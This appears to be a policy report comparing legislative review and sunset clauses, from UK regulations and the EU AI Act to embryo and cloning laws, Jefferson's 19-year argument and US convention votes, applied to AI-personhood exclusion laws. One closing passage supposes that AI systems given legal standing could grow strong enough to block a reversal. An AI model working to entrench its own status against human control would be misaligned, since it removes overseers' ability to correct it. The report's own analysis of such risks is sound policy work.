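In Britain, the department responsible for a regulation reviews it. Under a 2015 act, ministers who make regulations affecting business must normally include a review clause or explain publicly why they have not. The department then has about five years to publish a "post-implementation review" of whether the regulation has met its aims and whether to keep, change or repeal it. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent watchdog, assesses whether the evidence supports the department's recommendation. The government's tracker, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), covers only these regulations. It leaves out Acts of Parliament, which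 an exclusion law would more closely resemble.

In the EU, the European Commission normally writes the review and sends it to the two bodies that pass laws, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers. *Review clauses in EU legislation* (Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2024) found review clauses in 178 of the 240 laws that the two bodies passed jointly between January 2022 and September 2024. Laws passed in a hurry were less likely to have one, and 28 of the 37 emergency measures in the study had no review requirement.

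A late review usually has no legal consequences. Gibson and Kenche (2023), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives*, note that someone could take a British department to court for ignoring its duty to review a law, but few people have both the money and a reason to do so. The Canadian Bar Association says that voters' only remedy in Canada is to punish the government at an election.

### Late and missing reviews

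The table separates three things that a review clause might achieve. The records are much better on lateness than on the other two.

| | On time | Done at all | Followed by a change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| British regulations | Under 40% since 2018 | 47 reviews overdue in May 2026 | "Very rarely", according to the RPC |
| EU laws, reviews from 2013–2016 | 16 of 85 | No overall rate; auditors assessed 88 finished reviews | No count; 79 of the 88 stated an outcome or next steps |
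| Canadian statutes | No count; deadlines often missed | No reliable count | No count |

The EU figures come from the European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), which examined reviews by four Commission departments. The average delay was just over a year, and the Commission rarely explained it. Some delays were reasonable because national governments had been slow to apply the laws or send in data, so a review that met its deadline might have had little to report.

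In Britain, the RPC (2025) published its first league table of late departments in April 2025, listing 85 overdue reviews, more than 40 percent of them on transport rules. By December the total had fallen to 47, which suggests publicity helped. But it was still 47 the following May, according to RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), because new reviews had become overdue while departments made limited progress on the old ones. The energy department had promised to finish by autumn 2025, then by April 2026, and missed both dates.

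The backlog can also shrink without anyone doing a review. One review came off the science and technology department's list because a new law had made it unnecessary. Another RPC post, *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025), gives a rough idea of departments' priorities. Between the start of 2021 and February 2025, they sent the committee 30 reviews of existing rules and 140 assessments of new ones.

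Canada has many examples of late reviews but no reliable count of them. The first review of its Lobbying Act should have begun by June 2010, but the House took 106 sitting days after the deadline to assign a committee. Forward (2026), in *Establishing a Procedural Safeguard for Mandatory Statutory Reviews*, complains that the government ignored a 2012 deadline for reviewing the law that protects whistleblowers. A task force set up in 2022 has since recommended rewriting that law. In an April 2026 debate published by openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament acknowledged that the five-year review of the law on Parliament's intelligence committee was also behind schedule.

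A list in the House of Commons' *Parliamentary Committees*, compiled in late 2009 or after, shows why a count is difficult. Many of the reviews on it have no report listed. Some of these were not yet due, but the Referendum Act's review was due in June 1995, three years after the act took effect. A blank entry suggests that no committee reported, but the records could also be incomplete.

The Canadian Bar Association proposed that if nobody had assigned a committee by the deadline, the Speaker would have to do so within 30 days. Forward was still recommending the same change 13 years later.

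Australia does much better, with close to 100 percent of required reviews completed. Its Office of Impact Analysis publishes a list of overdue reviews, and the prime minister presses the ministers responsible. But Australia requires reviews mainly for rules with large effects or whose original assessment was missing or inadequate, so departments have fewer to do. Gibson and Kenche think support from senior politicians matters most. That support would be hard to get for an exclusion law, because a governor gains little by pressing for a report on a law that seldom affects anyone.

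### What happens to finished reviews

No published count supports the RPC's judgement that British reviews very rarely change the regulations, but Gibson chaired the committee, so he and Kenche were well placed to know. They describe a review of the 5p charge for plastic bags that should have helped ministers decide whether to raise it. The department finished the review in May 2021, after ministers had decided in February to double the charge and extend it to small shops.

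The European Commission failed to use a review that came in time. In November 2013 it reported that laboratory tests of car emissions might not reflect real driving, so cars on the road could be exceeding the legal limits. Two months later, it ignored the problem in its published assessment for a new emissions law. In September 2015 the Volkswagen scandal broke, over software that made diesel cars run more cleanly during tests. The review had identified the weakness in testing that made this cheating worthwhile, though it had not uncovered the cheating itself.

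The European Court of Auditors also checked whether legislators responded to the Commission's reports. Within six months of publication, the European Parliament had reacted to 17 of the 77 reports, for example by putting them on a committee agenda, and the Council had reacted to 27. The auditors caution that legislators may have used other reports later, or in ways that agendas and minutes don't record.

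A low rate of change doesn't prove that reviews are useless, since some laws work well without amendment. To judge whether reviews are useful, researchers would need to know how often legislators did nothing after reviewers recommended a change, which none of the British or EU figures measures.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes a limited human-primacy rule. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act has no end date, but Article 112 requires the Commission to carry out a long list of reviews. The main ones in the 2024 text are as follows.

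| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add high-risk areas, extend transparency duties or strengthen supervision |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs an AI agency |
| 2 August 2031 | How well authorities have enforced the Act |

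The Commission sends its findings to Parliament and the Council. It must propose amendments only "where appropriate" or "if necessary", so it decides whether a finding justifies an amendment. If it missed a deadline, Parliament could in principle sue it for failing to act, but the Act would stay in force.

The EU has already amended the Act without waiting for the main reviews. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The first had been due to start on 2 August 2026.

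No review of the whole Act was due before 2028, and the annual assessment covers only what belongs on the two lists, so neither can have prompted the postponement. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late and several countries had not appointed their regulators. The start date also put pressure on legislators, much as an expiry date does, because companies would have had to comply within days if the Omnibus had not passed.

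The Omnibus also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of real people. This change fell within the scope of the annual assessment, and in 2025 the Commission had asked the public whether the list of banned practices needed amending. But its November proposal did not include the ban. Parliament and the Council added it after a scandal in which Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of women and children. The annual assessment may have gathered useful views, but the scandal explains the ban much better.

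The postponement makes the remaining reviews less useful unless their dates move too. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke reports that the Commission recommends collecting three to four years of data before an evaluation. By August 2029, the oversight rule will have applied for 20 months to some systems and for a year to others. The 2028 evaluation falls on the day the duties begin for the second group of systems.

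The main deadlines in Article 112 have yet to arrive, so it has not failed. The Omnibus shows that legislators can revise a recent AI law quickly when businesses face costs and a date is approaching. An exclusion law would impose costs on few businesses, so its critics could not count on the same pressure.

### A standing committee instead of a date

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires the environment secretary to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which Rost offers as a model, but sets no date for a review. The committee can examine any government policy, at any stage, and report on whether ministers are properly considering how it might harm animals "as sentient beings". It can also recommend what they should do next. The secretary must then give Parliament a written response within three months, not counting long breaks in its sittings.

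The committee reports on how ministers made a decision but cannot overrule it, and ministers can fulfil their duty by explaining why they disagree with the report. The environment secretary appoints the committee's members, so a hostile minister could choose people unlikely to criticise the government.

A similar committee on AI could report on an important finding about AI systems immediately, even in the second year of a ten-year term, instead of waiting for a dated review. It could also choose its own subjects, whereas Rost's trigger depends on someone commissioning an assessment. But a committee with the British powers would look at policies one at a time. A legislature would have to explicitly assign it the review of an exclusion law.

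Scientific evidence widened the scope of the British act before it became law. The original bill covered only animals with backbones. The government had commissioned a review from Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics, who examined more than 300 scientific studies and recommended including octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Ministers accepted the advice in November 2021 and amended the bill. The bill had no expiry date, but it was still before Parliament, so the change needed only an amendment. A review of an existing exclusion law would have no bill to amend, unless the review clause required somebody to introduce one.

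### The risk of an accidental lapse

The main argument for a review clause is that a missed deadline does no immediate harm. Regulators and businesses can also plan without guessing whether a rule will stay in force.

Britain nearly tried expiry on a much larger scale. In September 2022 the government introduced a bill under which EU laws kept after Brexit would expire in December 2023 unless ministers decided to keep or replace them. It first counted about 2,400 such laws, but the total turned out to be nearly 4,000. Laws that officials had not found could have lapsed without anyone deciding to end them. In May 2023, after strong objections in Parliament, the government replaced the general expiry with a list of about 600 laws to repeal, almost all obsolete or duplicated elsewhere, according to Gibson and Kenche.

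The episode is good evidence against setting the same expiry date for thousands of laws, but weaker evidence against an end date for one short statute, because a legislature could easily put that date in its calendar. The argument for review without expiry is much stronger for a ban on superintelligence, because an accidental lapse would be far more dangerous.

Some designs put pressure on the reviewer without relying on expiry alone. From 2010, Britain's coalition government used clauses that required a review within five years and ended the regulation after seven unless ministers renewed it. Gibson and Kenche think this can work, but warn that a government may extend a popular rule without reviewing it. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that independent inspectors regularly review major US regulations. If an inspector found that a rule did more harm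 than good, the agency would have to repeal it, change it or justify it again with new evidence.

Manns' proposal would give a bad review a consequence but leave the rule in place in the meantime. It is harder to apply to an exclusion law because the legislature would have to respond, and it can repeal or ignore its own duty to do so. An ordinary review clause can still put evidence in front of legislators and the public if it names the reviewer and funds the work. Members who want to change the law can then use the report to argue for a vote, but they will still need a majority to pass a new bill.

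## Scheduled reviews of laws on embryos and cloning

In 2002 Australia's Parliament banned all human cloning and ordered an independent review of the ban. In 2006, after the review, it legalised some of the research it had forbidden. France, Israel and the United States have also set dates for laws on embryos or cloning to expire or be reviewed. These laws are the closest precedent for an exclusion law, because they temporarily settle how to treat an entity whose moral status people dispute. Some people think an embryo a few days old deserves the same protection as a child, and others think it deserves little more than any other group of cells.

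### Australia's Lockhart Review

In December 2002 the Australian Parliament passed two acts, one on cloning and one on embryo research. They banned every kind of human cloning but let licensed researchers use embryos left over from fertility treatment. The vote to ban cloning was unanimous. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008) explains that both acts contained review clauses calling for one independent committee to examine them together in 2005.

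These clauses were much more specific than the Canadian one on conflicts of interest. The minister had to choose reviewers whom the states accepted, and the reviewers had to report to Parliament and the state governments within three years. Their terms of reference covered community standards and developments in fertility treatment and in medical research and its possible uses. They also had to consult widely and recommend any amendments they thought the acts needed.

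In June 2005, the government appointed a six-person committee led by John Lockhart, a former Federal Court judge. Beran (2005), in *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning*, reports that the committee reviewed more than 1,000 written submissions and heard from more than 100 people in six months. The group, formally the Legislation Review Committee (2005), delivered its reports on 19 December, exactly three years after the acts became law, and presented them as a consensus.

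The committee made 54 recommendations, listed in full in the Parliament of Australia's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations*. It recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning (producing a cloned baby) but letting licensed scientists create cloned embryos for research and grow them for up to 14 days. Scientists hoped to use these embryos to grow stem cells that matched a particular patient. The committee argued that the more good an activity might do, the stronger and more widely shared an objection has to be to justify a ban. It didn't try to prove whether an embryo is a person.

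The review clause could not force any further action, and in mid-2006 the cabinet decided to leave the law alone. Prime Minister John Howard allowed a conscience vote, in which members need not follow their party, only after some members of his own party pressed for one. Senator Kay Patterson then introduced a bill based on the report. She had been the health minister responsible for the 2002 ban and had since changed her mind about research cloning. The bill followed most of the report's recommendations, according to a comparison by the Parliament of Australia, but the Senate removed a proposal to let scientists use animal eggs.

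The Australian Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 32 on 7 November 2006. Tied votes fail in the Senate, so the bill would have been defeated if one supporter had switched sides. The House of Representatives approved it by 82 to 62 in December. According to Echo Education, Howard, his two deputies and the Labor leader, Kevin Rudd, all opposed the change. The bill would almost certainly have failed if the parties had told their members how to vote.

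New science contributed less to the change in the law than the terms of reference might suggest. The best-known advance since the ban was the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk's claim in 2005 to have made patient-matched stem cells from cloned embryos. Four days after Lockhart's committee reported, investigators in Seoul announced that Hwang had fabricated his results. Parliament still changed the law, although the fraud had weakened the scientific case for research cloning since the committee wrote its report. A celebrated result could likewise be discredited just after an expert panel on AI consciousness reports.

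The 2006 amendments required a second review three years after they took effect, according to NHMRC, the national medical research council. Peter Heerey, another former judge, led it. The Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review* (2011) recommended keeping the basic structure of the law. Most of its 33 recommendations clarified existing rules or left them unchanged, and no major change followed. Australia's next important reform, in 2022, allowed mitochondrial donation, a technique that uses part of a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. A Senate inquiry and another conscience vote led to that reform, without a scheduled review.

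### France's revision dates

Since 1994, each of France's main bioethics laws has set a deadline for Parliament to re-examine it. The old law stays in force if Parliament misses the deadline, as it has every time so far.

| Law | Deadline for the next revision | Next revision became law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1999 | August 2004 | 5 years |
| 2004 | 2009 | July 2011 | 2 years |
| 2011 | 2018 | August 2021 | 3 years |
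| 2021 | August 2028 | Under preparation | |

The first delay came mainly after the review itself. Parliament's office for evaluating science and technology (OPECST) finished its assessment in early 1999, but the government did not introduce a bill until 2001, and the 2002 elections then interrupted the debate.

In the 2004 revision, Parliament made reproductive cloning a serious crime and banned cloning for research, but let scientists work on spare embryos as an exception for five years. In 2011 it kept the general ban on embryo research and removed the time limit on the exceptions. The 2021 law opened fertility treatment to lesbian couples and single women, allowed people conceived with donated eggs or sperm to learn who the donor was, and relaxed the rules on embryonic stem cells.

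Parliament made one of the biggest changes outside the schedule in 2013, when it replaced the general ban on embryo research with a permit system. A group of senators had proposed the bill. Parliament held no national consultation first, although its own 2011 law had called for one before such reforms. The Constitutional Council still upheld the new law.

These consultations, the états généraux de la bioéthique, combine public meetings, expert hearings, online contributions and a panel of citizens. France held the first in 2009. The national ethics committee, the CCNE, must now organise one at least every five years if nobody proposes a reform in the meantime (Assemblée nationale, 2026).

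The CCNE later told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale that it had been extremely neutral while collecting views in the 2018 consultation on revising the law. It published a summary in June, then made about fifty proposals of its own in September. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE dit oui à la PMA et aux diagnostics prénataux* (2018) reports that these included wider access to fertility treatment. It also reports that the CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, said the proposals reflected majority support within the committee, not a consensus. He had earlier acknowledged to the same newspaper that activists may have monopolised some subjects and that the consultation hadn't reached enough people in the suburbs and rural France.

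OPECST then had to evaluate the consultation, and did so in July 2019, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Examen du rapport sur l'évaluation* (2019). Emmanuel Macron had already promised the main reform, wider access to fertility treatment, when he ran for president in 2017, and many participants in the consultation opposed it. The National Assembly gave its final approval in June 2021, by 326 votes to 115. The scheduled revision gave Macron's government an occasion to carry out the promise, and the consultation gave opponents a long public hearing, but the election probably influenced the outcome more than either did.

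The next revision is under way. Thirty citizens, drawn by lot from volunteers aged 21 to 78, met for three three-day sessions between February and April 2026, according to the national economic and social council, which ran the panel (CESE, 2026). The CCNE's *Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026) summarises their advice on two questions. On 7 July, the CCNE released its report on the whole consultation, along with a press kit, *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026).

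OPECST has also evaluated the 2021 law. The law gave it four years, until August 2025, but OPECST published *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2026) in June 2026, about ten months late. After the consultation report, the remaining steps are OPECST's evaluation of that report, the CCNE's opinion and a government bill. France elects a president in spring 2027, so the next government will probably have to get the bill through Parliament before August 2028.

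### Israel's temporary ban on cloning

Israel's ban on human cloning is the closest match to Rost's proposal, because the ban itself expires. The Knesset passed it unanimously on 29 December 1998, as BioWorld reported, nearly two years after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. The law forbids creating a person by cloning or from eggs or sperm with permanent genetic changes. Its first term was five years.

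*The Israeli Approach to Cloning and Embryonic Research* (Ben-Or, 2000) explains why Israel gave its cloning law a five-year term. Most of the scientists and doctors who spoke to the Knesset committee opposed legislation on research, and legislators did not want an outdated ban to remain in force. They took the five-year term from a US advisory commission, which had recommended reviewing restrictions on cloning after three to five years. (Congress never passed a ban on human cloning.) A 1997 UNESCO declaration had stated that cloning violates human dignity, but the legislators chose not to say this in the law and instead left cloning's effect on dignity to be examined during the five years. An advisory committee had to report every year on the science and on whether the prohibitions should continue. Ohio's bill does the opposite with AI sentience, settling the question in law instead of leaving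 it open for review.

The first renewal was disputed. The Knesset's science committee wanted to make the ban permanent, and its chair, Melli Polishuk-Bloch, told Hayadan (2004), an Israeli science site, that nobody needs to be a professor of bioethics to oppose cloning. The ministers of health and science wanted another five years, and the Knesset sided with them. Interest had grown as the decision approached. Knesset minutes from November 2003 list the chair as the only legislator at a session on whether to extend the law, while Knesset minutes from 1 March 2004 list 14 legislators and the science minister.

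Israel's ban on human cloning took effect on 7 January 1999 for five years. The State of Israel's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention* (1999) gives 31 March 2004 as the publication date of the first extension, so the ban had lapsed for almost three months. The next extension was also late, according to Siegel-Itzkovich, who covered it for the Jerusalem Post. Neither gap did any known harm, because nobody in Israel was ready to clone a person. But both happened even though almost all legislators supported the ban, and opponents of sunset clauses worry about this kind of accidental lapse.

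The government asked for another five years in 2009, and the committee chose seven. Scientists had argued that a permanent ban would discourage even lawful cloning research, because researchers would fear having to abandon it later. Their argument was plausible, since Ben-Or had found in 2000 that some scientists avoided embryo research because they wrongly believed Israeli law prohibited it. Rost similarly fears that officials will read exclusion laws too broadly. The committee's new chair, Meir Sheetrit, thought cloning people would be unethical even if it became safe, but supported a temporary law. BioEdge's *Israeli Knesset extends moratorium on human cloning* reports that a feminist group called for a complete ban.

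Later renewals adjusted the ban's scope. The original definition covered any method of making a genetic copy of a person. The 2004 amendment narrowed it to particular techniques, such as moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. Legislators then worried that someone could avoid the ban by inventing another technique (Harkov, 2016, *Clone wars*). In 2016 they broadened the definition and extended the law to 2020. The vote was 31 to 2, according to The Jerusalem Post.

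The Knesset renewed the ban again in 2020, until 29 May 2024. In February 2024 a government bill proposed extending the ban to 31 May 2029. The bill would also forbid creating a person from genetically altered cells other than eggs or sperm, because scientists may learn to do this. One reason to keep the law temporary, according to the bill's explanatory notes, is that a new method could appear within four or five years. The advisory committee had recommended the extension. In March 2024 legislators sent the bill to the science committee, according to the Knesset's minutes. It is unclear whether the bill passed in time. If it did not, the ban has lapsed for a third time.

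Israel's legislators have reconsidered how long the ban should last and what it should cover. They never seriously considered letting people clone babies, so the renewals do not show what would happen if the evidence favored ending the ban.

### The Dickey-Wicker Amendment

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment stops the US health department, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. Privately funded research remains lawful. Congress first enacted the amendment in January 1996, after an NIH panel had recommended federal funding for some of this research. Because the amendment is part of the annual budget, it lapses each year unless Congress renews it.

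Congress has renewed the amendment every year, 30 times up to the 2026 budget. The current temporary spending law carries over the previous year's conditions, so the amendment is still in force. Its wording has hardly changed. In the late 1990s Congress added a definition of an embryo that covers cloned ones, and in 2005 it corrected a reference to another regulation.

Federal policy changed much more than the amendment did. The amendment's text doesn't mention human embryonic stem cells, which scientists isolated in 1998. The health department's lawyers decided that these cells were not embryos, so the NIH could fund work on them as long as private money had paid for extracting them. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited that funding to cells that already existed. On 9 March 2009 President Obama removed the restriction, and two days later he signed a budget that contained the same amendment.

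In 2006 and 2007 Congress passed bills to expand stem cell funding, and Bush vetoed both. But these were separate bills that would have left the Dickey-Wicker amendment in place. Members who wanted to change the amendment had to contest the health budget, and few did.

The routine renewals later had a legal effect. Two scientists sued to stop the funding, and in 2010 a judge agreed that it violated the amendment. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2011, by two votes to one. It found the text ambiguous and reasoned in part that Congress had kept re-enacting the same words while knowing that the government was funding stem cell research. A court could treat an exclusion law the same way. If officials read a bar on AI personhood very broadly, and the legislature renewed the bar for years without comment, a judge might conclude that legislators agreed with the officials.

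### What went with real change

| | Design | Result | Reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Independent review; law stays in force | Research cloning legalised in 2006; little change after the 2011 report | Yes, after both reviews |
| France | Parliament must re-examine the law; law stays in force | Three major revisions, all late | Yes, each time |
| Israel | Ban expires unless renewed | At least four renewals, some with a new definition | Partly |
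| United States | Funding ban expires with each budget | 30 renewals with almost the same text | Very little |

Four countries are too few to isolate a cause, but expiry dates explain the differences poorly. The two countries that changed their laws most required reviews but set no expiry dates, and the law that changed least was the one that expired most often.

In Australia, an independent expert body helped by giving Patterson a detailed proposal to turn into a bill. Heerey's committee had a similar task, but its report led to little change. By 2011 researchers already had most of what they had wanted in 2005, and since 2007 they had been able to make stem cells similar to embryonic ones from ordinary skin cells. Public hearings preceded both large and small changes, so they don't explain much by themselves either.

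New science does not reliably predict how these laws will change, either. Israel broadened its ban in response to new science, but France's most contested change in 2021 concerned who could have fertility treatment, which doctors had been able to provide for decades. In the United States, the text of the amendment barely changed after a major discovery.

The clearest difference is whether legislators vote on a separate bill or on a line in a budget. In Australia, France and Israel, they voted on a bill about embryos or cloning and could amend its terms. In Australia, the conscience vote also prevented party leaders from blocking a change that most members wanted. A state could copy both features by requiring a separate bill after each review of an exclusion law and by asking party leaders to allow a conscience vote, although it could not force them to.

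Even when a review is scheduled, somebody has to want the law changed. Researchers and patients' groups campaigned for looser rules on embryos, and couples and single women wanted fertility treatment. Exclusion laws have few such campaigners.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of the embryo reforms gave people more freedom to use embryos. Changing an exclusion law could instead give the entity itself a legal status and leave people somewhat worse off. The record therefore shows that legislatures will revise rules about a disputed entity when humans stand to benefit, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so for the entity's sake.

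Lockhart's committee could rely on well-established facts about embryo development. The 14-day limit falls at about the time when the first sign of a body axis appears, and people with different moral views could accept it as a practical boundary. But researchers have no agreed sign of consciousness in an AI system, and the systems change between reviews. A review of an exclusion law might therefore learn more from new evidence but have more trouble agreeing on what it means.

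The largest difference is in power, since an embryo cannot own a company, influence the panel reviewing its status or resist a later change in the law. If France decided in 2028 that it had relaxed its embryo rules too far, Parliament could tighten them. If a legislature gave AI systems property or political standing, the systems or the companies behind them might become strong enough to prevent a reversal. Embryo law is a useful precedent for reviewing what a statute says about AI consciousness or moral status, but it offers almost no guidance on when a legislature could safely relax a rule that keeps powerful AI systems under human control.

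## How long a rule should run before review

The laws on embryos and cloning ran for one to seven years before legislators had to review or renew them. Rost proposed ten years for an exclusion law but did not explain the number. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson made one of the few attempts to derive a number from a principle. He argued that a law loses its authority once most of the adults who were alive when it passed have died. Using a mortality table, he calculated that this takes 19 years.

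### Jefferson's 19 years

Jefferson concluded that one generation cannot bind the next. He held that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they have a right to use it and take its income without owning it. He reasoned that heirs have to pay a dead man's debts only because the laws of their society require it, and that no higher society exists to impose the same duty on a whole generation.

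Generations overlap, so Jefferson needed a way to tell when one had replaced another. He imagined a country in which the same number of people are born every year and die at the ages given in a table by the French naturalist Buffon. Half of the people over 21 alive on any given day would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He applied this limit to public debt first, then to every constitution and every law.

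People now live much longer, so the same method gives a longer term. Suppose adults are spread evenly between the ages of 21 and 81, and all die at 81. Half of them will be dead after 30 years. The result depends on how long people live, not on how quickly the facts behind a law change, so it works better as an upper limit than as a recommended term.

Jefferson also argued for temporary laws on practical grounds. He expected critics to say that a later generation could simply repeal a law it disliked. He replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal, so a temporary law is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

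The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, arrived at almost the same interval. His draft constitution for France, presented in February 1793, required a national convention in the twentieth year to review and improve the text. The French assembly adopted a different constitution that June. Condorcet's plan was closer to a review clause than to a sunset clause. Jefferson later moved toward review as well, recommending in an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval that Virginia's constitution provide for its own revision every 19 or 20 years.

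Evidence cannot settle the argument from human dignity, but the generational argument is still a reason to revisit it. People who have grown up with AI systems may see it differently, and on Jefferson's principle they should get to decide for themselves.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that Jefferson's idea was a great one but did not fit "the course of human affairs". He had different objections for constitutions, debts and ordinary laws.

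Madison thought that a constitution people revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist. If nobody acted in time, the country could have no government. He also pointed out that the living inherit improvements as well as debts. The Americans of 1790 had borrowed to win their independence, and later generations would benefit from it.

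Most rules on property are ordinary laws. If ordinary laws all expired together, people who wanted to restore the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones, and property would lose value as the date approached. Jefferson had argued that obstacles make a law hard to repeal, and Madison replied that the same obstacles would make an expiring law just as hard to renew. He preferred to assume that people consent to a law when they don't object to it. Without some such assumption, he argued, people would not be bound by existing laws when they came of age, and society would have to pass every law again for them.

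Madison supported some end dates. He had won one for the import duties of 1789, and he told Jefferson that the principle would be a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens. His objection to expiring property laws applies more strongly to an end date for a ban on superintelligence than to one for an exclusion law, because little would change at first if an exclusion law lapsed.

Legal scholars still argue about this. Sanford Levinson's *Our Undemocratic Constitution* (2006) draws on Jefferson and calls for a new national convention because the amendment process makes important changes almost impossible. Ilan Wurman took the title of his 2017 book, *A Debt Against the Living*, from Madison's side of the argument. In *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a video from the conservative legal group the Federalist Society, he explains Madison's point that people who benefit from the Constitution owe something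 to those who made it.

The debt argument is stronger for a constitution than for an exclusion law. Later generations might owe something for a system of government that has kept the peace, but it is hard to see what they would owe for a one-sentence definition of "person". The debt would be more plausible if the law had kept AI companies accountable through a dangerous period. Even then, gratitude would be a reason to review the law carefully rather than leave it alone.

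### Automatic votes on state conventions

Fourteen US states have adopted something like Condorcet's plan. Their constitutions require a regular vote on whether to call a convention to revise them. According to Ballotpedia's *Convention-referred constitutional amendment*, five states hold this vote every 10 years, Michigan every 16 and eight every 20.

A yes vote does not by itself change the constitution. As WCMU (2026) explained to Michigan voters, elected delegates would write a new constitution, and voters would then accept or reject it. If they rejected it, the old one would stay in force.

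The table counts the votes held in these states since 1970. Most of the results come from concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*. Rhode Island's 2024 result, with 62.4 percent voting no, comes from the state's *2024 General Election* (2024). The table leaves out Montana's 1970 vote because the state did not yet have an automatic question. It includes a few repeat votes, such as Hawaii's in 1998.

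| | Votes | More yes than no | Led to a convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 1980s | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1990s | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2000s | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010s | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020–2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Rhode Island was the last state to approve a convention, in 1984, with 53.8 percent in favour. The convention proposed 14 amendments, which went to the voters in 1986. None of the 38 votes since 1984 has led to a convention.

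In two of those 38 votes, more people voted yes than no, with 50.6 percent favouring a convention in Hawaii in 1996 and 54.4 percent in Maryland in 2010. According to concon.info, legislators in both states used vague wording to argue that a convention needed a majority of everyone who had voted in the election, including those who skipped the question.

Oklahoma's legislature has refused since 1970 to hold the required vote on whether to call a constitutional convention. In 1994 it asked voters to remove the requirement. They declined, but it still did not hold the vote. concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information* also reports that Iowa's voters approved a convention in the early 1920s, but their legislature never passed the law needed to hold one. So even a date written into a constitution does not guarantee a review if legislators have to organise it and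 don't want to.

### Michigan's vote in November 2026

Michigan voters had their turn on 3 November 2026 and rejected a constitutional convention by about three to one. The Associated Press called the result at 9:40 that evening, with 15 percent of the votes counted and 75.5 percent of those against (Dailey, 2026, *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*). The state certified its election results on 23 November (Jackson, 2026, *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout*).

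The convention question was on the ballot only because 16 years had passed. Michigan Public's *The Mids* (2026) said it was hard to research because there was "no real movement behind it". The opposition was well organised. House (2026), in *Michigan elections*, reports that business groups, unions and issue campaigns spent nearly $3 million against the proposal. They argued that a convention would waste money, create years of uncertainty and let special interests rewrite the constitution. Some warned that delegates could undo the abortion rights voters added in 2022. Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan both opposed the convention, despite being on opposite sides of the abortion debate.

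Michigan's 2010 debate had gone much the same way. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s*, political rivals each feared that the other side would control the convention. The Detroit Free Press supported a convention because it wanted to change how the state chose its Supreme Court justices. But anyone who wants a convention to change one part of a constitution has to weigh that against the risk to every other part.

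On the day Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention, they approved Proposal 2, which bans campaign spending by regulated utilities and large state contractors. The difference was probably that they could read the text of Proposal 2, whereas the convention question asked them to reopen the whole constitution without knowing what would replace it. A scheduled review of an exclusion law should be less frightening because it would cover only one statute, but it would have the same weakness if nobody had written an alternative by the review date.

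The state votes also allow a rough comparison of intervals. Of the 53 votes, 30 were in states that now ask voters every 10 years and 23 were in states with longer intervals. All four conventions came from the ten-year states. This is only weak evidence that shorter intervals work better, because the ten-year states are mostly small and have not approved a convention for 42 years either. Michigan will vote on the question again in 2042, according to Citizens Research Council's *Michigan Constitutional Issues* (2026).

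### The 25-year renewal of the Voting Rights Act

A long term can also leave a law in force after the facts written into it are out of date. Section 5 of the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress wanted to stop officials from inventing new ways to keep Black citizens from voting as soon as courts struck down the old ones.

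A formula in Section 4 of the Voting Rights Act determined which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules. At first it covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of adults were registered for, or voted in, the 1964 presidential election. The approval requirement, in Section 5, was temporary, and Congress renewed it four times.

| Year passed or renewed | Length of term | Latest election used in the formula |
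|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 years | 1964 |
| 1970 | 5 years | 1968 |
| 1975 | 7 years | 1972 |
| 1982 | 25 years | 1972 |
| 2006 | 25 years | 1972 |

Congress added newer election results in both renewals with short terms, but in neither renewal with a 25-year term. Two renewals of each kind are too few to show that the length of the term made the difference.

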